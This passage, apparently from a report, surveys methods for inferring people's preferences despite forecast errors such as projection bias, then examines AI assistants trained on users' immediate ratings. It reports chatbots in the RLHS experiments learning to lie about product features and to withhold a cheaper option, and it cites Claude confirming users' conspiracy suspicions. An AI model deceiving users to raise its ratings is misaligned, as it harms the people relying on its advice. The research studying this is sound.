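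*Supervised Reward Inference* reran the grid tests without modelling how people decide. Its method trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. With 5,000 examples, the method scored close to the maximum for every type of simulated person.

The method can undo a large error if the error is consistent. In one test with a simulated robot arm, the demonstrations only circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. The robot scored 0 if it stayed as far from the goal as it started and 1 if it was at the goal throughout. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93, and one trained on the true rewards scored 0.96. Reaching 0.93 took 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations each, the score fell to 0.50.

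For diners, the labels would have to be measurements of how much they enjoyed their food, which a simulator can't supply. The new behaviour must also come from the same kind of situation as the examples. A system trained on people who order after a snack would misread the orders of people who haven't eaten all day.

### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased people can be easier to learn from than rational ones when the learner has the correct model of their bias. They started from the standard equation for planning well and changed one part at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality, including impatience, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They then simulated people of each kind in small random environments. For seven of the eight kinds, some degree of irrationality made the person's rewards easier to infer than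 perfect rationality did.

In a driving simulation, a learner could infer more about a driver's preferences when the driver was short-sighted. A far-sighted driver merged between two other cars whether or not she cared much about speed, so her driving revealed almost nothing about her preferences. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, while one who cared less merged normally. There were four possible sets of preferences, and the learner started by giving each a probability of 25%. After watching the most short-sighted driver, it did as well as if it had given the true set a probability of 50%. After watching the far-sighted driver, it did no better than when it started.

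A known projection bias doesn't help in the same way with meals A and B. Part of the person's predicted gap comes from her present hunger, so her choices depend less on what she will enjoy later. With α known to be 0.4, the analyst needs more than twice as many choices to estimate g as precisely as for someone who forecasts accurately. Her choices also contain information about her tastes when hungry, but this is useful only if the analyst doesn't already know them.

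When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as unbiased but noisy, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored people's behaviour and kept its prior. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed only noise. Even assuming a different form of short-sightedness from the real one helped.

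The meal example works similarly. If her true α is 0.4, an analyst who assumes 0.2 still picks the right meal, while one who assumes no bias picks the wrong one. But if her forecasts are accurate, an analyst who assumes an α of 0.31 overcorrects and serves B when A is better by 0.2.

### Newer models of biased choice

In *Probe*, Li and Zhao (2023) tried to learn each shopper's projection bias from purchase records. A shopper who wants one video game can buy it alone or in a discounted bundle with a second game. The bundle is worthwhile only if she will want the second game later. Li and Zhao estimate the actual chance of this from past purchases, then raise it to a power specific to that shopper to get the chance she perceives. If the actual chance is 50%, a power of 0.5 makes it seem like 71% and a power of 2 makes it seem like 25%. They avoid the weighted average used here because it requires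 knowing the person's true future preferences, which an analyst may not know.

Li and Zhao's model allows shoppers to misjudge whether they will need a game, but not how much they will enjoy it. It also assumes that a given game is worth the same to everyone who uses it, so a shopper who likes owning many games would tend to look biased. They report that the model predicts purchases better than earlier methods, but better prediction doesn't show that the model has separated bias from taste.

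Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended the approach to other cognitive limitations. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model people who act sensibly on mistaken beliefs. In a navigation task, their method tracks a simulated user's beliefs from move to move while estimating how quickly the user forgets. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers the attentional biases of simulated drivers in scenarios taken from real roads. It takes the drivers' rewards as known, so it infers their biases but not what they value.

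Two papers relax the assumption that a person's bias is always the same. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies people who overlook some features of a task until a robot draws their attention to them. It infers a single reward function for each person, but lets her be less reliable about some features before the robot's prompt than after it. An analyst of meals could similarly assume one set of tastes and let the error differ between choices made when hungry and choices made when full. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models treat a person's way of acting as fixed over time, and infers rewards from people who are still learning. People's predictions of their feelings can also improve when they keep reporting how they feel, so a single α might fit neither the beginning nor the end of a long record.

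Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an AI system could discover a user's bias from her actions alone. In their simplest case, the user mistakes failures for successes at a fixed rate. If an option succeeds 40% of the time and she sees a quarter of its failures as successes, she acts exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 55% of the time. The system cannot tell the two users apart, however long it watches them.

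Unlike a fixed bias, confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. The more certain she is that an option is good, the more of its failures she overlooks. Biechy and colleagues prove that a system can expose this bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, but a biased user who was confident enough initially keeps choosing it. They leave open whether a system could also detect confirmation bias just by observing her choices, and they show that the test can miss a fixed bias.

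Deliberately giving someone a series of bad experiences is an unpleasant way to learn about her. With projection bias, the analyst can intervene more gently by offering her something to eat before she orders, which changes her state.

### Checking the error model

A good error model should predict choices in states that the analyst didn't use to fit it. One of the two pairs from before has accurate forecasts and A better by 0.2, and the other has an α of 0.4 and B better by 1. Suppose that on some evenings she eats a little before ordering, just enough to like A and B equally at that moment. The meal still comes after her usual snack. The unbiased pair predicts that she will again pick A 55% of the time, and the biased pair predicts 35%.

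If she picks A on 7 of 20 such evenings, the odds in favour of the biased pair rise by a factor of 5. If she picks it on 35 of 100, they rise by a factor of about 3,000. If she picks it on 80 of 100, both pairs are wrong and the analyst needs a different model.

Accurate predictions don't prove that a model is right. Shah and colleagues tested a version of their second method without the near-perfect starting point. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the full method. But the rewards it inferred earned only 3% of the maximum, compared with 88% for the full method. A learner can predict moves correctly from the wrong rewards if errors in its model of planning offset the errors in the rewards.

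A second check is to hold back some of her stated forecasts and compare them with those the model implies. On the evenings when she has eaten a little, the biased pair implies that she expects to enjoy B more by 1.2 points on her rating scale, while the unbiased pair implies that she expects to enjoy A more by 0.4 points. If she says she expects to enjoy B more but keeps ordering A, something other than expected enjoyment is influencing her orders, and the analyst shouldn't attribute the whole discrepancy to α.

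This check would have been useful for the snack experiment. If the workers who ordered fruit had said they would enjoy chocolate more, their orders would have looked like attempts at self-control. The estimates of 0.31 and 0.44 would then be a poor basis for the prior.

Finally, the analyst can repeat the calculation with different priors. The original hungry choices alone leave the prior unchanged, whether the analyst starts by giving the biased pair a 20% or an 80% chance of being right. Serving B is better in both cases, though only slightly at 20%, where the average loss per meal is 0.2 from serving A and 0.16 from serving B. Serving A becomes better only if the biased pair's probability is below one in six.

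The prior for tastes also matters. If gaps as large as 1 are half as common as gaps of about 0.2, odds of four to one in favour of the biased pair fall to two to one. If the answer depends as much on the prior after 10,000 choices as it did after 100, the analyst needs a different kind of data.

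## Relying on choices made with accurate forecasts

An analyst who doesn't trust any model of the error can look for choices made without it, such as a choice between meals A and B made after the snack. If the person then picks A 27% of the time, the logit formula implies that B is better by 1, and the analyst needs neither a value for α nor a prior.

### Choosing in the state in which one will eat

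Köszegi and Rabin build a general method on choices of this kind. They look for circumstances in which a particular mistake is unlikely, and infer the person's preferences from her choices in them. In one example, Fiona believes that after six heads in a row a coin is due to land tails. Her bets after a run of heads look erratic to anyone who doesn't know about this belief. But before she has seen any flips, she treats heads and tails as equally likely, so her bets reveal her attitude to risk as clearly as those of Giles, who never makes the mistake.

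For tastes that change with a person's state, the assumption is that for every state, there is at least one state, either the same or a different one, in which she understands what she would enjoy in the first. With hunger, it is plausibly the same state, because people know what food is worth to them at their current level of hunger.

Such choices rank the dishes separately for each state. They don't show whether a dish eaten in one state is worth more than a different dish eaten in another. Suppose a canteen can give a customer one free dish this week. It could be a main course on Tuesday, when she will have just eaten, or a starter on Thursday, when she will be hungry. The dishes are worth this much to her:

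| Dish | Worth when hungry | Worth when full |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | $16 | $6 |
| Starter | $8 | $2 |

The starter on Thursday is the better gift, because it is worth $8 and the main course on Tuesday is worth $6. But if her α is 0.5, she will choose the main course whenever the canteen asks. If she is hungry at the time, she expects Tuesday's main course to be worth $11, halfway between $6 and $16. If she is full, she correctly values the main course at $6 but expects Thursday's starter to be worth $5, halfway between $2 and $8. Köszegi and Rabin point out that both errors can lead to the same wrong choice. Because she chooses the main course either way, an analyst who checked only for consistency would find nothing wrong.

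Their solution is to value both dishes against the same good, one whose worth doesn't depend on her state, such as retirement savings. On Tuesday, once she is full, the canteen finds that she would give up at most $6 for a main course to eat at once. On Thursday, while she is hungry, it finds that she would give up at most $8 for a starter to eat at once. She never has to predict how food would taste in another state, and the two values are in the same unit.

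The comparison fails if her state also changes what money is worth to her. If hunger makes her so careless with money that she treats a dollar as 70 cents, the starter is really worth only $5.60, and the main course would have been the better gift. Taking the payment from her retirement savings should help, but some states affect people's finances as well as their tastes. In a related discussion of bets, Köszegi and Rabin mention an investor who is poorer when the stock market falls, and so values each extra dollar more. The same could be true of someone whose illness stops her from working.

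The two prices also measure only what the food adds in each state. The canteen can't tell from them whether she is better off hungry with a starter or full without one, so it can't use them to decide whether to offer her a snack first. The method settles every trade-off only when outside events determine which state she is in.

A bigger difficulty is that she may not judge correctly in any state. Someone who overrates dessert whether she is hungry or full will pay too much for it in both states. The state in which people consume something is also not always the best one to choose it in. Köszegi and Rabin suggest that people may understand their impulsive purchases better when they don't feel the impulse. If the workers in Amsterdam who took chocolate on the day were giving in to temptation, asking them to choose in the matching state added an error instead of removing one. Finally, someone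 who takes a job will go through so many states in it that no single moment of choice can match them all.

### Setting mistaken choices aside

Bernheim objects to methods that rely on a particular theory of how people make mistakes, because several theories usually fit the same choices. For example, someone who always gives extra weight to the present may be a patient person with an irrational attraction to immediate rewards, an impatient person who is irrationally anxious about the distant future, or a person containing a patient planner and a short-sighted doer who bargain over every choice. According to Bernheim, all three theories predict the same choices but have different implications for her welfare. Observing more of her choices therefore can't show which theory is right.

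Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that doesn't require the analyst to pick a theory. The analyst first discards choices that other evidence shows were based on a misunderstanding. Option x counts as better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when she could have either, the analyst leaves the two unranked.

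Suppose the diner can end her meal with cake, fruit or coffee, and an analyst knows of four choices:

| When she chooses | Options | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the meal, hungry | Cake, fruit, coffee | Cake |
| End of the meal, full | Cake, fruit | Fruit |
| End of the meal, full | Fruit, coffee | Coffee |
| End of the meal, full | Cake, coffee | Coffee |

If the analyst keeps all four choices, the rule ranks only coffee above fruit, because she never takes fruit when she could have coffee. Cake has no rank relative to either, since she chose it over both at the start of the meal and rejected it for each of them at the end. If the analyst discards the first choice as a mistake, the rule gives a complete ranking, with coffee first, fruit second and cake last.

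But the analyst has to justify discarding the first choice. The four choices show only that the diner's choices changed, and someone who discarded the last three instead would conclude that cake is best. Suppose she also said at the start that she expected to enjoy the cake 8 out of 10, then rated it 3 when she ate it. Her order then counts as a mistake under Bernheim's definition if the forecast influenced it.

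The rule leads to a different conclusion about a worker in Amsterdam who ordered fruit to restrain herself. If she knew she would enjoy chocolate more when the day came, she misunderstood nothing, so the analyst has to keep both her order for fruit and her later choice of chocolate. Because these choices conflict, neither snack counts as better. Köszegi and Rabin could reach a firmer conclusion about her, but they would first have to decide whether her judgement was sounder a week ahead or on the day.

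An analyst who overlooks a mistake can still reach a firm but wrong conclusion under the rule. The canteen's customer picks Tuesday's main course whether she is hungry or full when she chooses. Unless the analyst learns that her forecasts are wrong and discards these choices, the main course will count as better, although the starter is worth more to her. The rule can leave options unranked, which makes it less vulnerable to doubts about whether people have hidden consistent preferences, but this does not protect it against an error that is always in the same direction.

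The word "never" is also a problem when people make random slips. Suppose the diner chooses coffee over fruit 98% of the time. Over 100 meals, there is an 87% chance that she will take fruit at least once, and the rule would then leave the two unranked. An analyst could treat an occasional order of fruit as a slip, but would need some reason to think it was one. Otherwise the analyst is again assuming a model of error like the logit formula.

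### Choosing again after the experience

Matching the state doesn't help someone who has never had the experience. The analyst can instead let her try it and then ask her to choose again.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They randomly assigned some people to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. This group spent less time online and more on activities such as watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. Afterwards, they valued Facebook less than people who had kept using it, and used it much less.

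Economists often measure the benefit of a free service by how much people would need to be paid to give it up. Allcott and colleagues think that such measures may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. Suppose a woman wants $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks but, after going without it, would accept $80 for another four. If her price fell only because she had overestimated how much she would miss Facebook, $80 is the better estimate of its value to her, and her first answer was $20 too high.

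Projection bias could explain such a mistake. She names her first price while she is in the habit of checking Facebook every day, and she may assume the habit will stay as strong, though she would spend much of the four weeks less used to it. The rise in well-being also fits the idea that people expected to lose more than they did.

But the break could have lowered her valuation without correcting any mistake. She may have taken up running with a friend in the evenings, so Facebook is now worth less to her. Both of her answers could then have been accurate when she gave them. Lower use after the experiment doesn't show whether she had made a mistake, since she would use Facebook less in either case.

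An experimenter could learn more by asking people beforehand how much money they would want after a four-week break. If the woman correctly predicted $80, she knew that her attachment would weaken, and she may have taken that into account when she first asked for $100. The experimenter could also repeat the question after she had used Facebook every day for another month. If she asked for $100 again, that would suggest her valuation depended on habit. It would seem more likely that she had learned something lasting from the break if she still asked for $80, although her tastes could also have changed permanently.

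### Helping someone who is still learning

People usually try things a few at a time, so a system that watches them has to draw conclusions before they have finished. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help a person who is still finding out what she likes. In a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem, someone repeatedly picks from several options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The person choosing has to balance trying new options against returning to those that have given high rewards.

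In the assistive version, the person asks for an option, and the robot decides whether to give her that one or another. She then experiences the reward, which the robot can't observe. For example, a newcomer might ask a lunch app for soup, and the app might bring her curry instead. She finds out how much she enjoys the curry, but the app learns only from what she asks for next.

If she already knew her tastes and made only occasional slips, the app could bring whatever she had asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the app's total expected loss, compared with always bringing the best dish, would then stay below a fixed limit however long the app ran. The same policy can fail permanently with someone who is still learning her tastes. Suppose she knows how good the soup is, tries the curry once on a bad day and decides that soup is better. She keeps asking for soup and the app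 keeps bringing it, so neither gets evidence that the curry is usually much better.

The app can avoid this by occasionally bringing each dish regardless of what she asks for, so that she has enough experience to judge them all. It should do this less and less often but never stop, and otherwise bring the dish she has requested most often. If she asks most often for the dish that has been best so far, the share of lunches at which she gets an inferior dish shrinks towards zero.

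A person who chooses badly on her own can be easier to help than one who chooses well. Suppose each lunch is either good or bad, and a person asks for the same dish again after a good lunch and a different one after a bad lunch. She never settles on the best dish, because even the best dish is sometimes bad. But her next request always reveals whether she enjoyed the last lunch, so the app can choose as well as if she had rated every lunch.

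Chan and colleagues also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds. With a robot trained to help her, a person who used this strategy fell only 3.5 successes short of always having the best option, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help. Another simulated person chose the option with the best record nine times in ten and picked at random otherwise. A robot that correctly modelled how she learned gained her about two successes over the 50 rounds, while one that assumed she already knew her tastes left her with about four fewer than she would have had without help. That assumption made results worse for every kind of learner they tested except one.

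A robot that knew the person was learning could still do harm if it was wrong about how they learned. The robot trained on people who switch options after every bad result slightly lowered the score of the person who usually chose the option that had done best so far. The robot trained on that second kind of person, however, helped all four kinds of imperfect learner. The experiments involved no real people, and Chan and colleagues call for research on how people learn in practice.

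In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) let the robot observe the rewards and tell it that the person is too risk-averse. They report that the robot can then remove the bias from the team's choices, though their evaluation is brief. Observing the rewards also makes the robot's task much easier than that of an analyst, who usually can't observe a person's enjoyment.

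The guarantees for learners also depend on the person drawing the right lesson from each experience. People who don't learn to forecast their feelings may keep asking for the same disappointing dessert, and then what they ask for most often isn't what they have enjoyed most. In the basic model, rewards don't depend on the person's state, which Chan and colleagues list as a major limitation. If the newcomer always asks for lunch before her snack but eats it after the snack, her requests may still reflect how hungry she was when she asked, even after years of trying every dish.

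### Using someone else's experience

Using the experience of people who have already tried the options would be quicker. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert (2009) tested whether people forecast their feelings better when they know how somebody else felt. In one experiment, 25 undergraduates predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile, including his age, home town and favourite film. Others saw only how another woman had rated her date with him, from 1 to 100.

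Women who saw the other woman's rating made forecasts that were 49% closer to their later enjoyment. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, each woman received the other kind of information after making her forecast, so all the women had both kinds before the date. The ratings therefore probably did not make the forecasts more accurate by changing the dates themselves.

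In the other experiment, 88 students each wrote a story and were told that a peer would judge their personality from it. They predicted how they would feel if the peer put them in an unflattering category. Some read descriptions of the categories, while others read how one student had reacted to being put in that category. The second group's errors were 63% smaller. Participants in both experiments wrongly expected a description to be more useful than another person's reaction. In the dating experiment, 84% of the women said the photograph and profile would help them more with a future date.

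Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, write that people also expect a friend's reaction to be more informative than a stranger's, and would rather hear a friend's prediction of what they will like than how the friend felt. Eggleston and colleagues argue that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend.

An analyst could value meals A and B the same way. Suppose other people who ate both after a snack rated A 4.5 and B 5.5 on average, favouring B by 1 point. The person herself enjoyed B more by 2 points, so the other diners' ratings would have misjudged the difference by 1 point, compared with 2.4 for her own forecast. An analyst using their ratings would also have identified the better meal.

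Whether this works in general depends on how much people's tastes differ compared with how badly they forecast. If the person loved A and hated B, the other diners' average would mislead her, even if it included thousands more of them. The speed daters had little else to go on, since a home town and a favourite film reveal little about how enjoyable five minutes of conversation will be. A diner choosing between two dishes she has often eaten knows more, so a stranger's rating may add less.

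### People who have the experience and people who don't

Gilbert's experimenters decided which man each woman would meet, but people usually choose their own experiences. Suppose half of a restaurant's customers would rate a spicy dish 8 and the other half would rate it 2, and each customer knows which group they are in. Only the first group orders the dish, so its average rating is 8. If every customer tried it, the average would be 5. If an app predicted that every customer would rate the dish 8, its prediction would be 6 points too high for half of them, even though every rating it had collected was honest.

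Relying on the choices of experienced people has the same problem. Those who still use a product after a year are mostly those who liked it, and their willingness to pay for it is weak evidence of what it would be worth to someone who gave it up. Random assignment solves part of the problem. It let Allcott and colleagues compare people who left Facebook for four weeks with similar people who stayed. But the comparison covers only people willing to take part, and anyone who couldn't imagine a month without Facebook would probably have refused.

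An analyst can limit the differences between people by choosing similar ones. Gilbert argues that neighbours and friends are useful because people tend to live near and befriend those who share their tastes. He told Time that the best person to predict what marriage to someone would be like is a former spouse. He then had second thoughts, because he had been quite different with his second wife than with his first, though he added that he was almost certainly falling for the biases he studies by saying so. His first wife may know exactly what it was like to be married to him, but her experience may not predict what a later marriage to him would be like.

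The forecaster's tastes can also change. Suppose a woman would rate her first opera 3 out of 10 and her tenth 7. If she expects a 3, her forecast is right for her first visit but wrong for her tenth. Someone who has been to ten operas would recommend going, and after ten visits she would choose to go herself. An analyst who treated either the recommendation or her later choice as the accurate one would ignore the nine evenings it took her to acquire the taste, and couldn't explain why that choice should count for someone who doesn't want to become an opera lover.

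This is a problem for a system that decides what a person experiences. The robot in the assistive bandit assumes that people's tastes stay fixed, and that trying a new option only teaches them what they already like. If tastes can change, the robot may have created some of the preferences it records as discoveries. If repeated trips to the opera made a person like it more, for example, the robot would treat her growing demand as evidence that it had been right to keep sending her.

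## Asking people after the outcome instead of before it

A woman asks an AI assistant to find her somewhere to stay for a week. She would enjoy an inland cottage at 7 out of 10 and a seaside flat at only 6, because the flat faces a busy road. If the assistant describes both accurately, she expects a 7, books the cottage and rates the conversation 7. If it praises the flat's sea view and leaves out the road, she expects a 9, books the flat and rates the conversation 9. The developer collects her rating before the holiday, so training on it favours the conversation that leads to the worse holiday.

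Her rating is a forecast of how much she will enjoy the holiday, and it was accurate for the cottage but 3 points too high for the flat. A system can raise her rating by improving the holiday or by making her overestimate it, and not mentioning the road is easier than finding a better cottage.

This makes the problem worse than it was for the hungry diner. Her error came from her hunger, which the restaurant's app did not cause. An assistant can influence a person's forecast, and training will reinforce whatever wording raises it.

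Some ratings involve very little prediction. Someone who rates a joke has already heard it, and a programmer may have run the code before rating it. But the value of advice depends on what happens when people act on it, which they do seem to do. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. However, it also cites evidence that people seldom adopt moral advice that the system justifies badly.

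The obvious remedy is to ask the woman again when she gets home. Ratings people give before they know the consequences are called foresight feedback, and ratings they give afterwards are called hindsight feedback.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and people must act on bad advice before researchers can learn that it was bad. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the consequences instead.

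Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the shop's chatbot can see that a certain set lacks it. Leaving out her later actions and any discounting of the future, the value of a conversation to her can be calculated in two ways:

foresight value = sum over possible facts of (probability she gives the fact after the conversation × her utility if it is true)

hindsight value = sum over possible facts of (probability a simulator gives the fact × her utility if it is true)

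Suppose buying a TV with 8K is worth +1 to the shopper, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely tells her that the TV has 8K and she is 95% sure the claim is true, the foresight value of buying is 0.95 − 0.05, or +0.9. If it tells her the truth, she buys nothing and the value is 0, so foresight feedback rewards the lie. With a perfect simulator, the value of the purchase would be −1, which is below the 0 for buying nothing, so hindsight feedback rewards the truth.

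Even if the simulator is wrong about the resolution one time in five, it values the purchase at 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, so honesty still scores higher. The chatbot can't raise this score by lying more convincingly, because the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input. Liang and colleagues' central argument for the method is that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort her expectations.

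But a bad enough simulator would still do harm. If it were wrong about the resolution more than half the time, training would favour selling her the set. And if it overrated all large televisions, even an honest chatbot would learn to steer people towards them.

Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback gets closer to the ideal as the rater sees further ahead, assuming she follows the logit model and discounts the future. Each extra step she sees shrinks the maximum effect of the steps she can't see by a constant factor. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, seeing another 22 steps cuts that maximum to about a tenth.

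### Televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three settings, where a chatbot advises customers on shopping, restaurants or online courses. The customer has three options, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a restaurant's dessert. Only the chatbot can see the features, some of which are marked as unspecified, so the customer has to ask about them.

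The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated what happened after a purchase. It compared conversations with the chatbots of two shops and picked the service it preferred. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, plus 1,200 test cases.

They scored the customer's decision by what they call true utility, which is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet her requirement. If her purchase meets it, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. In one test case, two televisions had 8K resolution, one costing $1,438 and the other $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. A third television cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified.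 The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said it had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight directed her to the one at $1,438.

Satisfaction and true utility differed widely in the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. After training on immediate feedback with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method, the chatbot earned an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71, so customers would have done much better to leave the shop. With hindsight feedback, where the simulated customer learned how her own purchase turned out before comparing the shops, satisfaction was only 0.41 but true utility rose to +0.18. True utility was still +0.12 when Llama-2-7B itself served as the simulator, although it is a much weaker one. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course settings, while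 hindsight feedback improved true utility.

The effects also spread beyond shopping, although the researchers trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping conversations. On a set of tests for made-up information, the model scored 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

All of the training feedback came from a language model, so the researchers checked its judgments against people's in ten scenarios, with 30 people rating each. The model picked the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. This supports using the model to simulate how customers compare two chatbots, but it doesn't show that the model can predict how somebody would feel about a television after owning it for a year.

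### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked about the features and prices of three products, and decided whether to buy one. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the rest used one trained on simulated hindsight. All participants then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

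| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference of 0.05 between the chatbots' first ratings is tiny compared with the spread in individual ratings, which was about 1 point, so a developer who looked only at first ratings would think the chatbots were equally good. After people learned the outcome, the gap was more than a point in the other direction. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

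Asking people after the outcome didn't remove every incentive to mislead them. In one of the simulated conversations, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the hindsight-trained chatbot told her that only the $950 model met her requirement, and she bought it. She learned afterward only about the dishwasher she bought, so she wouldn't find out that the cheaper one also had adjustable racks.

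Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with "oracle hindsight", in which the simulated customer gets full information about the outcome, but real customers rarely see what they missed. The woman in the seaside flat can report that she enjoyed her week 6 out of 10, but she doesn't know that the cottage would have been a 7.

### Outcomes and how they feel

The participants had been wrong about whether a television had 8K resolution. Nobody asked them to predict how much they would enjoy it, and they didn't take one home. Because the experiment corrected a prediction about a fact, it is much weaker evidence about predictions of enjoyment.

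The formulas have the same limit, because foresight value and hindsight value use different probabilities but the same utilities. In the model, the customer may be wrong about which television she is getting, but not about what each one is worth to her. A perfectly accurate simulation of her evening would not stop the hungry diner from overrating the cake, because she already knows that she will be full by dessert.

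Even the later ratings in the study contain a forecast. The researchers asked participants to consider their long-term satisfaction, but participants gave the ratings moments after learning whether the product met the requirement, in a session that typically took less than five minutes. They could only imagine how they would feel later. Someone who expected to be furious about a missing feature for months might have stopped noticing it within a week.

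The study does indirectly support asking later. It shows that ratings at the end of a conversation can fail to reflect large errors, and that training on those ratings can make the errors more common. Neither finding seems limited to factual errors. If an assistant can raise its rating by claiming a flat is quiet, it can presumably also raise it by telling the woman she will feel like a new person after a week by the sea.

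A simulator could also try to predict feelings. It could report how similar buyers rated a television after three months, rather than that the set lacks 8K. Gilbert's speed daters received this kind of information when they learned how much another woman had enjoyed her date. But a language model that has learned about feelings largely from what people write may have learned from their forecasts as well as their accounts of experience, and could then repeat their mistakes. A developer would have to check its predictions against ratings from people who had used the product for some time.

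### How later reports go wrong

People can also be wrong about experiences they have already had. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. When asked which they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one.

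Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule. People judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted (duration neglect). Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the same pattern in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*. Patients reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and judged the whole procedure afterwards. Their judgements followed the worst pain and the pain at the end, and were almost unrelated to whether the procedure had taken a few minutes or an hour.

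In a later trial with 682 patients, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly chose some to have the instrument left in place for up to three extra minutes, which were uncomfortable but hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did.

The rule can reverse the ranking of two holidays. Suppose the woman would rate six days of one trip 8 and the last day 2, because of a miserable journey home, and would rate every day of another trip 6. The average day is 7.1 on the first trip and 6 on the second. But if her memory averages the peak and the end, she will later rate the first trip 5 and the second 6. An assistant trained on her reports would learn to recommend the second trip. It would also learn to give a lot of weight to last days, so a hotel could get recommended by offering a free dinner on the final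 evening.

Rationalisation causes a different error. Like the losing voters in Gilbert and colleagues' study, someone who has spent her savings on a kitchen has a reason to find things to like about it. If this makes her enjoy the kitchen more, her high rating is accurate, and her forecast was too low if she didn't anticipate the effect. If she only says she likes it to avoid looking foolish, the rating hides a mistake. A developer can't tell from the rating alone which has happened.

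People may also rate good advice poorly because they had bad luck. Suppose an assistant correctly says that a restaurant is excellent nine nights in ten, and the customer goes on a bad night. Her low rating accurately describes her evening but underrates the advice. This matters less with many customers, because the lucky and unlucky evenings average out. A simulator can also average out luck for a single customer by drawing many possible evenings for her.

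Changed tastes are a problem for later reports too. If an assistant talks someone into taking up opera, she may later report that she loves it, but the assistant helped create the taste she is judging by.

### Asking during the experience

The assistant could instead message the woman at random times during her holiday and ask how she is enjoying it. Adding up the answers gives each hour the same weight, so neither the peak nor the end dominates, and longer pleasures count for more. In the two-trip example, the daily ratings add up to more for the trip with the bad journey home, which did give her the better week.

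These reports also have problems. The messages interrupt the holiday and draw her attention to whatever they ask about. If she is asked how she likes the flat, she will think about the flat when she might otherwise have been thinking about lunch. A sum of momentary feelings also leaves out any other aims she has, such as reaching the top of a mountain.

A developer who has both daily ratings and a later overall rating can at least see where they disagree. If the daily ratings average 7.1 and the overall rating a week later is 5, the later rating is worth checking before anyone trains a model on it. If both are far below what the person predicted when she booked, together they are much stronger evidence of a forecast error than either would be alone.

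### What users of deployed assistants approve of

The shopping experiments used small models and invented customers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the same problem in a deployed assistant. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for conversations with Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential.

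Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, the potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, occurred in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. In many of these, the chatbot confirmed users' suspicions, such as that their family or the government was conspiring against them.

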